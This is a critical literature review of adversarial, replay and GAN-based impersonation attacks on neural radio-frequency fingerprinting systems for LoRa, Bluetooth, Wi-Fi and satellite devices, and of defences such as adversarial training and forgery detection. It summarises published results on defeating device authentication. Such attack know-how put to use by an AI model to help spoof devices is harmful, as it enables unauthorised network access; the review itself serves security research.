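Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded 1,000 packets from each of ten LoRa devices in an office. They trained a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which process a signal step by step and carry information from each step to the next.

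For their 2025 study, Ma and colleagues used 36,000 training packets per device, recordings spread over five months and a second group of ten devices. The receiver was two metres away, with a clear line of sight. All three networks correctly identified more than 92% of packets on each day tested.

Two of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each packet. The fast gradient sign method calculates once how to change each input value to increase the network's error. Projected gradient descent repeats that calculation in small steps and usually finds a more effective perturbation of the same power.

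In the 2025 study, an attacker with full knowledge of the network and its data used projected gradient descent to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. The perturbation had one thousandth of the power of the network's input (−30 dB). Accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing because the perturbation steers each packet away from its correct label. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect. In the 2023 study, a perturbation with about a third of that power (−35 dB) reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 1.4%.

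Ma and colleagues also report that much weaker perturbations worked. At −54 dB, or four millionths of the input's power, they give success rates of 96.2% for projected gradient descent and 87.2% for the single-step method. The first figure leaves an accuracy of 3.8%, slightly lower than the 5.2% that remained at −30 dB, when the perturbation was 250 times as powerful. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that every attack became more successful as its power increased. The discrepancy is small, but it leaves some doubt about how little power such an attack needs.

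For targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues chose device 7 as the target in both studies and counted how many of all the test packets the convolutional network classified as coming from it.

| Perturbation power relative to the input | Labelled as device 7, 2023 study | Labelled as device 7, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB (a thousandth) | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| −25 dB (about a three-hundredth) | 93.2% | 71.6% |
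| −5 dB (nearly a third) | not given | 98.9% |

If a tenth of the test packets came from device 7 and kept their correct label, the 21.3% means the attack redirected only about one in eight packets from the other devices, compared with about two in three at −25 dB.

The newer network was harder to steer towards a chosen label. Its larger training set may be the reason, but its design also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the design.

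In all these targeted tests, the attacker had the victim's network and data and calculated a new perturbation for each packet. Ma and colleagues consider this impractical over the air, since the attacker would have to receive a packet before working out how to alter it.

The recordings were also unusually clean. In the 2023 study, the signal was about ten million times as powerful as the noise (70 dB). Ma and colleagues also tested the attacks with artificial noise added. With perturbations at −40 dB, the GRU network mislabelled 42.2% of packets at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 dB and 91.3% at 20 dB. The noise itself may have caused many of the errors at 20 dB, where it was 100 times as powerful as the perturbation.

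Bao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared signals at 0 and 15 dB. Their perturbations did more damage to the cleaner signals. They attribute this to noise interfering with the calculation of the attack. Neither study tested signals weaker than the noise.

### One perturbation for every packet

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern intended to mislead the network on most packets, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. The attack may work well against LoRa because LoRa's preamble barely varies between packets. Ma and colleagues tested universal perturbations with attackers who knew progressively less about the victim.

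| Attacker's recordings | Attacker's network | Victim's network | Perturbation power relative to the input | Packets mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | The victim's own | LSTM | −40 dB (1/10,000) | about 80% |
| The victim's own | The victim's own | GRU | −40 dB (1/10,000) | about 60% |
| Separate recordings of the same ten devices | LSTM with a smaller first layer | LSTM | −30 dB (1/1,000) | 88.2% |
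| Ten other devices | GRU with a smaller first layer | GRU | −25 dB (about 1/300) | over 75% |
| Ten other devices | GRU | Convolutional | −18 dB (about 1/60) | 81.7% |

The power and the victim's network change from row to row, so the last column does not directly show how much each loss of knowledge weakens the attack. Using one pattern for every packet clearly weakens it. At −40 dB, perturbations calculated separately for each packet misled the two recurrent networks almost every time.

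The last row is the most demanding test for the attacker, because the perturbation also missed the beginning of each packet. It still caused an error rate 81.3 percentage points higher than noise of the same power did. Ma and colleagues give the result as 81.7% in their abstract but 80.5% in their conclusion, and do not explain the difference. That small gap matters less than the fact that the 81.7% comes from just one of the nine combinations of the attacker's three networks with the victim's three.

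The success rate of a universal perturbation levels off near 90% as its power increases. With enough power, it makes the network assign every packet to the same device, and the tenth of the packets that come from that device are still labeled correctly. An operator who looked at the labels would probably notice that all ten sensors' packets were attributed to one sensor.

Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably use a universal perturbation to impersonate any device without knowing the design of the victim's network. But in their tests of these perturbations, they count any wrong label as a success and do not let the attacker choose which device to impersonate. In all their tests with a chosen device, the attacker had full knowledge. The results for universal perturbations show that an attacker with little knowledge can cause devices to be misidentified, but not that the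 attacker can pass as the particular device whose key was stolen.

The power needed to mislead the networks varied greatly. A universal perturbation at −40 dB caused an error rate of about 80% in the LSTM network, while causing 83.8% in the convolutional network took a perturbation at −16 dB, about 250 times as powerful. All the networks performed well without an attack, so their ordinary accuracy did not indicate how easily each could be misled.

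Ma and colleagues also calculated perturbations on each of six networks and tried them on the other five. They suggest that perturbations transfer better between networks with similar designs. Consistent with this, perturbations made for one recurrent network caused error rates of 87 to 90% in the others. But the two convolutional networks differed by only two layers, and perturbations made for one misled the other in only 52.3% or 57.4% of cases. Most perturbations made for recurrent networks worked better against both convolutional networks. An attacker may therefore not need to guess the right type of network.

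The perturbations also remained effective over time. Ma and colleagues calculated them from recordings made in August and September 2022 and applied them to packets recorded between 28 December and 6 January. The success rate varied from day to day but did not decline significantly. A trained network's weaknesses probably remain until somebody retrains it, even though a device's fingerprint may drift over four months.

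If the same ratios applied to radio power, these attacks would need little power to make a gateway reject genuine packets. LoRa can decode packets weaker than the noise, so a jammer that transmits only noise needs a fairly strong signal to block them. An attacker could instead spoil the fingerprint with just a sixtieth of the packet's power and leave the message readable. On a network that uses fingerprints as an alarm, the same attack would cause so many false alarms that the operator might start to ignore them.

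### What the decibels measure

The ratios do not translate directly into radio power, however. Ma and colleagues define the perturbation-to-signal ratio as

PSR = 10·log₁₀(P_v / P_x)

where P_v is the power of the perturbation and P_x that of the signal, both measured in the channel-independent spectrogram. The ratio therefore compares two sets of numbers at the classifier's input, not two radio signals at an antenna.

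Two interfering signals with the same radio power can affect the input very differently. As a simplified example, suppose that, at one frequency, two neighbouring columns of the original spectrogram contain the values 2 and 4. Dividing the second by the first gives an input value of 2. A signal that raises them to 2.2 and 4.4 leaves the input at 2. An equally powerful signal that changes them to 1.8 and 4.4 raises the input to 2.44, an increase of 22%.

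An attacker transmitting over the air might therefore need more or less power than the reported ratios suggest. There may also be no radio signal that produces the required change, because each column is used in two divisions and the attacker cannot set every result independently.

The experiment also cannot show whether a gateway could still decode a packet altered this way, because Ma and colleagues altered only the spectrogram and had no altered radio packet whose bits they could check. They point out that the original and altered spectrograms look identical, and take this as a sign that the attack did little damage to the signal.

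In a test labelled "real-time", Ma and colleagues started the perturbation slightly after the beginning of each packet, as an attacker who waits for a packet would have to. It misled the networks less often than a complete, perfectly aligned perturbation, but more often than one added without regard to timing. Increasing the perturbation's power made up for much of the lost effectiveness.

This test was still a software emulation and did not include any difference between the attacker's and victim's carrier frequencies. It does show that an attacker missing the start of the preamble would not be enough to protect the classifier. Whether a real transmitter could deliver a working perturbation in time remains untested.

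### Two LoRa devices and two synthetic rogues

Sagduyu and Erpek added their perturbations directly to the I/Q samples, so their power ratios are closer to what a receiver would measure. They used published outdoor recordings of two Pycom boards, made at 5 metres. They also simulated two rogue devices by generating signals with nearly the same statistical distribution as the real ones. One network distinguished the two devices, and another separated legitimate signals from rogue ones.

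Without an attack, the convolutional version of the first network was 90.6% accurate on a mixture of real and synthetic signals. The second network was 97.6% accurate, accepting 2.9% of the rogue signals and refusing 2.0% of the legitimate ones.

The task may have been easier than these error rates suggest. One synthetic rogue differed in power from the device it imitated by more than 2 dB, a factor of about 1.6. Sagduyu and Erpek did not preprocess the signals, whereas most LoRa fingerprinting systems scale every packet to a standard power, which would remove this clue.

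The networks also based each decision on only 32 I/Q pairs, which cover 32 microseconds. A chirp at the settings used lasts 1,024 microseconds, so each input contained about 1/32 of a chirp. A system that combined all eight preamble chirps would have far more data for each decision and could respond quite differently to a perturbation.

The attacker used the single-step method, with half the signal's power (−3 dB). The table gives the results for the convolutional network that distinguished the two devices, before Sagduyu and Erpek retrained it as a defence.

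| Network for which the attacker designed the perturbation | Wrong device labels |
|---|---|
| The device classifier itself | 98.7% |
| The rogue detector | 56.2% |
| Both at once | 69.4% |

With only two devices, random guessing would mislabel half the signals, so 56.2% is a weak result for the attacker, especially at a power much higher than Ma and colleagues used in most of their tests. The compromise perturbation, which would let one transmission attack both networks, did only moderately better.

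An error rate of 98.7% means that the network swapped the two labels almost every time. Because only one wrong label is possible, an untargeted attack on this network is also a targeted one. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much harder it would be to obtain one particular label out of ten or a hundred.

Sagduyu and Erpek also trained a single network to perform both tasks. In the test closest to unauthorised access, they tried to make signals from the second rogue device pass as legitimate signals from the first real device. With enough power, the attack on the convolutional version succeeded more than 90% of the time on each task. If both figures refer to the same signals, at least 80% of those signals received both labels the attacker wanted. But the rogue signals were synthetic and never passed through an attacker's radio.

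An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Attacks on LoRa Device Identification and Rogue Signal Detection* (Sagduyu and Erpek, 2023), gives the same accuracies without an attack but numbers the two classifiers the other way round. In both versions, "Classifier 1" better resists a perturbation made for the other classifier, but this label refers to the rogue detector in the 2023 paper and the device classifier in the later one. Unless the experiment changed between versions, one of them attributes these results to the wrong classifier, and it is unclear which classifier is more resistant.

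The two-device study demonstrates that perturbations can reverse both kinds of decision, including the decision to reject a rogue signal. It is too small to estimate how often this would happen at a gateway with many enrolled devices.

### Devices that disguise their own signals

A device can also alter its own transmission, which avoids the difficulty of adding one radio signal to another in mid-air. The main risk is that the message becomes unreadable. In a 2026 simulation, Yao and colleagues trained a system to disguise a device's identity by misleading fingerprint classifiers while keeping communication reliable. Albousayri and Hamdaoui welcome the attention to bit errors but point out that the simulation leaves the effects of real hardware and channels largely unexplored.

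Some researchers want to disguise a transmitter's fingerprint for privacy. Yao, Chen and Gui (2026), in *A radio frequency fingerprint concealment method*, trained a network to model the reverse of a transmitter's distortions. The device applies these reverse distortions before it transmits, and the hardware's own distortions then largely cancel them. They report that this considerably reduced the accuracy of several common identification systems across different transmitters, noise levels and echoes.

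The method in *HidePrint* (2024) is simpler, since the transmitter only adds slight random noise to its own signal. The noise reduced identification to the level of guessing in every scenario tested, while lowering the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver by just 0.1 dB. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found weak noise harmless, but they added it to the classifier's input rather than to the waveform at the transmitter. The two experiments are therefore not equivalent, though a classifier that withstands one kind of noise may still not withstand another.

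*HidePrint* also includes a way for the device to reveal its fingerprint to selected receivers, so that its own gateway could still recognise it. A gateway that requires a matching fingerprint would otherwise reject the disguised device, so hiding a fingerprint is of little use to a thief with a stolen key.

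## Tests of replay and impersonation

The perturbation tests on LoRa altered packets that genuine devices had sent, but a thief with a stolen key has to send a complete packet from another radio. Researchers have tested two ways of getting such a signal past a fingerprint check. In replay, the attacker records a device's signal and transmits it again. In impersonation, the attacker sends a new signal meant to pass as the device's. The experiments with real radios used Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, ZigBee or satellite signals, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to LoRa.

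### Why replay seemed likely to fail

Early researchers expected the attacker's own hardware to give a replay away. If we ignore noise, the victim's receiver records a genuine packet as

y = R_V( h * F_T(x) )

and a replayed one as

y = R_V( h_2 * F_A( R_A( h_1 * F_T(x) ) ) )

Here F_T is the target device's distortion and R_V is that of the victim's receiver. The replayed signal also passes through the attacker's receiver, R_A, and transmitter, F_A. It crosses two channels, h_1 on the way to the attacker and h_2 on the way to the victim. Each of these steps can move the signal away from the genuine fingerprint.

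According to *Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems* (2013), authentication by fingerprint rested on the belief that the variations it relies on are "difficult, if not impossible, to control and duplicate". Danev and colleagues had already challenged this belief in 2010 by replaying signals with an arbitrary waveform generator, a laboratory instrument that reproduces a recorded waveform very precisely. In *SATversary* (2025), Smailes, Köhler and colleagues consider this equipment too expensive for many attackers.

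Rehman, Sowerby and Coghill reviewed earlier impersonation attacks in *Analysis of impersonation attacks on systems using RF fingerprinting and low-end receivers* (2014). Attacks on fingerprints based on modulation errors had achieved success rates of up to 100%, while fingerprints based on the burst at switch-on had resisted attack. Edman and Yener had reached a 70% success rate with more ordinary equipment. But each of these studies had used only one receiver.

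Rehman and colleagues tested seven inexpensive software-defined radios of the same design. One radio recorded the others' Wi-Fi preambles and replayed them, and the other six served as both enrolled devices and receivers. The system compared the frequency content of each preamble with stored examples, without a neural network.

Most of the replays failed, and the outcome depended on the receiver. The attacker passed as transmitter 1 at receiver 4 but not at receiver 5. When a different radio served as the attacker, it passed as two of the transmitters, but only at receivers 1 and 2. Rehman and colleagues concluded that a cheap receiver's distortions help protect it, because the attacker does not know them.

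However, the same distortions made genuine devices harder to recognise. Receiver 4, which mistook a replay for transmitter 1, was also the best at recognising the genuine transmitter. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, it identified transmitter 1 correctly 94% of the time, compared with 30 to 80% for the other receivers.

The study may also make replay look less effective than it was, because it counted a replay as successful only if the receiver accepted more than half of the signals. An attacker who got 40% of signals accepted would have counted as a failure but could still have got many packets through.

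Rehman and colleagues add that a device with a very unusual fingerprint may be easier to impersonate. If no other enrolled device is similar, the classifier may assign a wide region to that device, and an imperfect replay can fall inside it.

### Replay against a satellite receiver

Smailes and colleagues tested replay against SatIQ, a neural system that authenticates transmitters on Iridium communication satellites. Fingerprinting is useful for old satellites that lack cryptographic protection because they are hard to upgrade in orbit. SatIQ turns each message header into a fingerprint, compares it with stored examples and rejects the message if the distance is too large. This lets it reject transmitters it doesn't know, which a closed-set classifier cannot do.

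The researchers passed recorded messages through two software-defined radios, connected either by cable or through a wireless channel emulator. In some tests, the attacker also adjusted the messages with a neural network to hide the effects of its own hardware. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Connection between the radios | Plain replay | Adjusted replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
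| Emulated rural channel with a line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Emulated city channel without a line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The cable test is the most direct test of the early argument, because it adds the distortions of the attacker's radios but no further wireless channel. SatIQ did only somewhat better than guessing in this test. Plain replays were easier to detect after they had passed through an emulated channel, so the channel provided much of the protection. The adjusted replays largely overcame the rural channel but not the city one.

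The replaying radios did leave traces. When Smailes and colleagues trained another network to recognise replays, it detected them almost perfectly. SatIQ had learned to tell satellite transmitters apart, and the differences that help with that may not be the ones that reveal a replay.

SatIQ performed better on an earlier set of replayed messages. Its equal error rate was 18.8% when it compared each message with one stored example and 7.7% when it compared each message with 16. The 18.8% rate is the fairer one to compare with the results in the table, which also come from comparing pairs of messages. The gap between 18.8% and 39.1% shows how much the result can depend on the equipment and conditions of the test.

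Smailes and colleagues also tested additive perturbations against SatIQ, assuming the attacker had the trained network. They set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine messages. Adding a perturbation at a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the message's power (−40 to −30 dB) made SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages. Ordinary noise had the same effect at about half the message's power.

Perturbations were much less useful for getting replays accepted. SatIQ accepted fewer than 10% of the perturbed replays until the perturbation was strong enough to replace the message altogether, and even then the rate barely exceeded 30%. Acceptance is harder to achieve because the attacker has to move a signal into one particular region, whereas moving it out of that region in any direction causes a refusal. An attack that can block a sensor's readings with very little power may therefore be nearly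 useless for impersonating that sensor.

### An outsider that does not imitate anyone

The July 2025 Wi-Fi study *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* used six software-defined radios of the same model. Four were enrolled devices, one was the access point and one belonged to the attacker, who was about two metres from the access point. No transmitter had a direct line of sight to a receiver. A convolutional network used I/Q samples to assign each signal to one of the four enrolled devices.

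In one test, the attacker transmitted ordinary Wi-Fi frames without a perturbation. The frames contained either random data or the same data that the enrolled devices had repeated during training.

| Label assigned to the attacker | Repeated frames | Frames with random data |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 1.86% | 13.8% |
| Device 2 | 0% | 0.49% |
| Device 3 | 0.09% | 48.03% |
| Device 4 | 98.06% | 37.68% |

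Every repeated frame was bound to be labelled as an authorised device, because there were no other labels, but 98.06% of them received the same label. A thief who had stolen device 4's key would have passed almost every time, while one with device 2's key would never have passed. A thief who had stolen one of the four keys at random would have had an average chance of passing of 25% in either column, the same as with random guessing.

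The researchers attribute the concentration to what they call entangled features. Raw samples contain the transmitter's distortions, the pattern of the frame and traces of the room around the access point. Signals that reach a fixed receiver in a small room tend to arrive along a few shared paths, even when the transmitters are in different places. The network may learn all these features together, in which case an unfamiliar radio that sends a familiar frame in the same room produces several of the features the network associates with an authorised device.

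The results changed when the attacker sent random data, although the attacker's hardware was the same in both cases. The network's answer must therefore have depended on the content of the frame as well as on the radio, which supports part of this account.

It is less clear that the room was responsible. The attacker's hardware might have resembled device 4's more than the other devices', in which case even a network that had learned only hardware features would have consistently chosen device 4. The experiment used only one attacking radio. Testing several with clearly different distortions could help separate the two explanations, because if they all received label 4, their hardware would be an unlikely cause.

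The network trained on repeated frames also recognised the genuine devices well in a later test. The researchers say that both the time and place had changed, but they list the same location for the training and test recordings. This makes the result weaker evidence that the network can recognise devices regardless of the room.

The same study reports a replay success rate of 95.96%. For this test, the researchers trained the network on frames with random data, on which it was 99.95% accurate. When they recorded the genuine devices again two hours later in another place, the network identified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases. By replaying signals recorded during training, the attacker could pass as devices 2, 3 and 4 more than 95% of the time.

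The overall figure is hard to interpret. The researchers call the attack untargeted, so any authorised label counts as a success. A network with only authorised labels should therefore give a success rate of 100%, but they report a lower rate and do not explain why.

The study also does not make clear whether the tested signals had passed through the attacker's transmitter. It describes the attack data as recordings made by the attacker's radio and lists no recording of the replay at the access point. If the network classified the attacker's recordings directly, the test left out F_A, the distortion that was supposed to make replay fail. This uncertainty makes the 95.96% weaker evidence about replay than it first appears.

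### Signals produced by generative models

A generative model is a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one such model produces forgeries while a second network learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (2020) reports that GAN-generated signals passed as genuine more often than random or replayed signals. The attack worked better when the attacker had several antennas and worse when the receiver did.

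*Deep Neural Networks for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Merchant, 2019) studies networks that verify the identity of ZigBee devices, which are short-range, low-power radios. The networks could reject devices they had never seen, but when trained only on real devices, they could not reliably reject signals from a generative adversarial network (GAN). Testing only with ordinary unenrolled radios would not have revealed this weakness.

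Deng, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Intrusion Into RF Fingerprint Authorized Wireless Communications With Generative-Adversarial-Network-Based Attackers*, made the forged signals more realistic by including power amplifier distortion. According to Albousayri and Hamdaoui, both Merchant's and Deng's attacks assumed full access to the victim's classifier.

Xu and colleagues built on *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (2022), which introduced a colluder who compares the attacker's signals with the target's. They report that the earlier attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only in simple channels. In a room with many signal reflections, the colluder and the victim receive different versions of the same signal, so the victim may reject a forgery that the colluder accepts.

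Channel-resistant fingerprints reduce this difficulty. They are meant to look the same wherever the receiver is, so the colluder can use its own measurements to estimate what the victim will measure. When Xu and colleagues tried to imitate raw I/Q samples, the victim's classifier assigned labels almost at random, but imitation usually worked when the system used a channel-resistant fingerprint. A feature that helps a gateway recognise a sensor after a move may therefore also help an attacker imitate the sensor from elsewhere.

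Xu and colleagues summarise the success rate as over 95% across different channels, but some of their own results are far lower.

| Simulated channel | Success without a direct path | Success with a strong direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 97.4% | nearly 100% |
| Office B | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vehicle | 12.4% | 99.8% |

With ten enrolled devices, random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The attack therefore did no better, or only slightly better, than guessing in one of the channels without a direct path, and much worse than guessing in another.

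I/Q imbalance was the only hardware impairment in the simulation, so two numbers described each transmitter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated devices could be too similar to each other, which affected the results for some devices.

### Imitating a chosen Bluetooth device

In 2022, Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub wrote that resistance to impersonation distinguishes fingerprints from conventional cryptography. In 2026, Hamdaoui and Albousayri published the most extensive test of targeted impersonation among these studies and concluded that current neural fingerprinting systems have a fundamental weakness.

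The experiment used 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. An attempt succeeded only if the victim's closed-set classifier identified the signal as coming from the intended device. In the main test, the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

With 12 enrolled devices and direct injection, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Giving the attacker access to the victim's equipment made little difference, so keeping the receiver and the network secret provided little protection in this test.

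With all 31 devices enrolled, the two versions of the attack succeeded 39.6% and 50.3% of the time. These rates are much lower, but still at least 12 times the 3.2% expected from guessing. Albousayri and Hamdaoui attribute the decline to the growing number of devices with similar distortions, which also makes genuine devices harder to distinguish. They say they averaged the results for each network size over 30 different groups of devices, but only one group of 31 can be chosen from 31 devices, so the figures for the full set depend on that single group.

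The attack also worked when the victim's network used a part of the packet that the attacker had not analysed, although success fell by 8.5 to 13.7%. This suggests that the attacker had captured lasting properties of the hardware rather than just copying one stretch of signal.

#### Comparison with two earlier attacks

Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested Xu's method on the Bluetooth recordings. It performed very well when the attacker had the victim's receiver and classifier, but failed without the classifier, even when the attacker had the receiver. The surrogate that Xu suggested could replace the victim's classifier therefore did not work in this test.

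They also tried adding perturbations without imitating the target's hardware. Small perturbations did only a few percentage points better than guessing. Larger ones succeeded about 63% of the time, but only with full access, and they caused the receiver to misread 14.63% of the bits. If the errors occurred independently, a 32-bit sequence would arrive intact less than 1% of the time, so the receiver could hardly ever read the message even if the network identified the sender as the target device.

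This is a serious practical objection to targeted perturbations, though the exact error rate applies to one kind of perturbation on Bluetooth signals and may differ for LoRa, which uses a different modulation.

#### Results over the air

When the attacker transmitted the imitations, their success fell as the signal became weaker relative to the noise.

| Connection to the victim's receiver | Signal-to-noise ratio |
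|---|---|
| Cable | about 38 dB |
| 1.5 metres, clear line of sight | about 26 dB |
| 1.5 metres, metal reflector in the way | 13.5–16 dB |
| 7 metres, many echoes | 9–13 dB |

The attacker's transmitter distorted the imitation, as expected from the early argument. This lowered the success rate by up to 20%, but correcting for the distortion brought it close to the results from direct injection.

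The attack also transferred to victims with different kinds of neural network. It succeeded slightly more often against three of the other designs than against the attacker's own. A recurrent network was the hardest to deceive, especially when the signal was weak.

These are strong results for an attacker without access to the victim's equipment, but other conditions favoured the attacker. The victim's network was trained on clean recordings made by cable, after each device had warmed up for six minutes. The attacker and victim had the same model of receiver. Most importantly, the classifier could not reject a poor imitation, so a signal only had to resemble the target more than it resembled any other enrolled device.

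### How far the findings apply to LoRa

LoRa devices have the same general kinds of hardware impairment as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, and researchers use similar neural networks to recognise them, which is a good reason to take the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth results seriously. But there is much less direct evidence for LoRa. Shen and colleagues tested unenrolled radios that did not imitate other devices, and Sagduyu and Erpek generated their rogue signals in software. Neither study shows how often a real radio could pass as a chosen LoRa device.

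The Wi-Fi experiment used a bandwidth closer to LoRa's than to ordinary Wi-Fi's. Its radios took 192,000 samples per second, so the signals occupied at most 192 kHz, whereas LoRa often uses 125 kHz and an ordinary Wi-Fi channel about 20 MHz. The repeated frames also resemble LoRa's preamble, because every device sends the same pattern. If a neural network trained on LoRa signals learns the effects of the room along with those of the hardware, it might also mistake an outsider's standard preamble for a known device's.

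There is more reason for concern about a LoRa system that works on raw samples than about one designed to remove the channel's effects. Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub's LoRa network lost much of its accuracy on a new day or in a new place, which suggests that its results depended on more than the hardware. The channel-independent spectrogram should reduce this problem, but Xu's simulation suggests that such features could make deliberate imitation easier. Only a test with real LoRa transmitters could show which effect matters more.

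The Bluetooth devices also differed clearly in their carrier frequency offsets, and the main classifier used raw samples that preserved these differences. Many LoRa systems cancel the offset before classification, so copying it would not help an attacker get past the neural network. The attacker would have to reproduce the remaining distortions, which may be harder, and would also have to match the offset if the system checks it separately.

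The over-the-air Bluetooth tests also covered at most 7 metres, at signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 9 dB or more, whereas LoRa can operate over kilometres and below 0 dB. Imitation became less successful as the signal weakened, so it might fail under those conditions. But genuine LoRa fingerprints also become unreliable at low signal-to-noise ratios, and a gateway that tolerated more variation to keep accepting them would make imitation easier.

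A LoRa network with thousands of sensors could still be vulnerable, even though attacks succeeded less often with 31 Bluetooth devices than with 12. In a closed-set classifier, each additional device adds a label that a forged signal might receive rather than the target's. A gateway could instead compare a packet only with the stored fingerprint of the device named in its address. The result would then depend on how close the forgery came to that fingerprint and how much variation the gateway allowed, and the number of other devices would have no direct effect.

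Even if replayed packets often fool the fingerprint classifier, the network may still reject them because LoRaWAN uses a frame counter. The greater concern is a thief who uses a stolen key to send new packets. The Bluetooth study comes closest to this case among the experiments with real radios, because its attacker could choose both the device to imitate and the content of the message. The study did not test LoRa or a classifier that could reject a transmission.

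## Tests of defences

Researchers have tried several ways to make fingerprint classifiers harder to deceive, but a defence can look better than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. Suppose A is the set of all attacks that an adversary could carry out against a defended system. The system's true accuracy under attack is

min over a in A of accuracy(a)

because a capable adversary would choose the attack that works best. A laboratory can try only a few members of A, so the lowest accuracy it finds may still be higher than the true minimum. If it tries only attacks designed for the undefended network, the gap may be large, since the defence has changed the network and other attacks may now work better.

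A stricter test uses adaptive attacks, which take full account of the defence. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) notes that only a few studies include them. Testers can reasonably assume that an attacker knows the defence, because vendors sell the same gateway to many customers and anyone can buy one to study. LoRaWAN's designers made the same assumption when they published its algorithms and kept only the keys secret.

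### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers add perturbations to the training signals but keep the correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore the perturbations. They look for network parameters θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

where x is a signal, y its correct label, δ a perturbation of limited size and L the network's error. The inner maximum is the most damaging perturbation for each signal, and E averages over the training signals. Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so engineers use a known attack to approximate it.

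Sagduyu and Erpek used the single-step method for this on their two LoRa devices and two synthetic rogues. The table shows results for their convolutional networks, with perturbations at half the signal's power (−3 dB).

| Network's task | Perturbation designed for | Wrong labels under attack, before and after | Accuracy without attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling devices apart | This network | 98.7% → 0.3% | 90.6% → 96.0% |
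| Telling devices apart | The rogue detector | 56.2% → 2.8% | 90.6% → 96.3% |
| Telling devices apart | Both networks | 69.4% → 6.8% | 90.6% → 90.2% |
| Telling devices apart, in a network that performs both tasks | Both tasks | 90.6% → 6.1% | 94.8% → 89.4% |
| Detecting rogues, in the same network | Both tasks | 72.3% → 6.0% | 97.9% → 95.0% |

The defence greatly reduced errors in every row. It also raised accuracy on ordinary signals in the first two rows, but the network that performed both tasks lost about five percentage points of that accuracy when telling devices apart and three when detecting rogue devices.

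The 0.3% error rate on altered signals is suspiciously low, because the retrained network mislabelled 4.0% of ordinary signals. One possible explanation is that the perturbations revealed the correct labels. The attack uses the correct label to calculate each perturbation, and a network trained on many of them may learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This effect is known from image classifiers, where it is called label leaking. If it happened here, the network would be unable to infer labels this way under a different attack.

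Sagduyu and Erpek do not say whether they recalculated the perturbations for the retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the test was not adaptive. They also tested the defence only against untargeted attacks, so it is unclear whether the defence would stop a rogue signal from passing as a chosen device.

They acknowledge that the defence is "not guaranteed to work against unseen attack types". Kim and colleagues prefer other defences for the same reason, since the receiver has to know which attack to train against. This matters in practice for LoRa, because Ma and colleagues found that an iterative attack was more powerful than the single-step one. They call for countermeasures but do not report testing adversarial training.

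### Teaching a network to recognise forgeries

Adversarial training can also teach the network to give forged signals a new label, "adversary". Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, using six software-defined radios connected to a seventh by cable. Their system turns 100,000 I/Q samples into an image. It divides the plane of possible I and Q values into 224 by 224 tiles, and the number of samples in each tile sets the brightness of one pixel. A standard image-recognition network then identifies the radio.

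Without an attack, the network identified every radio correctly. Pictures forged by a generative adversarial network reduced its accuracy to less than 32% for three radios, but by at most 18 percentage points for the others. Papangelo and colleagues attribute the difference to how steady each radio's signal was. When a radio's samples vary more over time, the network learns to tolerate more variation, so a forgery can pass more easily.

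After training with the extra label, the neural network rejected more than 99% of the forgeries, but its accuracy on genuine radios fell from 100% to 98%. The paper warns that this loss could become a problem in large networks of devices. If a gateway refused every misidentified packet, an operator with 1,000 sensors reporting hourly would lose about 20 readings an hour. The same generators produced the forgeries for training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the neural network would recognise forgeries from another generator.

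They also trained the network to resist perturbations. At the strongest level tested, this network was about 81% accurate overall, but only 52% accurate for the radio with the least steady signal. They say they used the single-step method, which calculates a direction for each change, but also that they changed the pixels by random whole numbers of up to five. If the changes were random, the test measured resistance to noise, which is much easier to achieve than resistance to calculated changes.

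Smailes and colleagues show how much a forgery detector can depend on the attacker's equipment. They trained a generative adversarial network to disguise replayed satellite messages, then used its detecting half to defend the receiver.

| Source of the replays | Equal error rate of the new detector |
|---|---|
| The radios used in training | 0.4% |
| Other radios of the same model | 0.4% |
| An earlier data set, made with a different model of radio | 15.9% |

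SatIQ, the original fingerprinting system, had an equal error rate of 7.7% on the earlier data set with the same number of stored examples, about half the new detector's rate. The last row is the most relevant to a real network because a defender cannot choose the attacker's radio. Smailes and colleagues recommend training the detector with several types of radio before anyone relies on it, though they had not yet tried this.

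Unusually, the detector needs examples from only one genuine transmitter, whereas SatIQ had to learn from many, because the detector learns to distinguish genuine messages from replayed ones. An operator could therefore use the detector to protect a single satellite.

### Rejecting uncertain matches

A simpler defence is to reject a signal when the network's highest probability is too low. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* tested a threshold of 95% against the outside radio that sent ordinary Wi-Fi frames without imitating another device. The network rejected 21.19% of the signals in one condition and 5.13% in the other.

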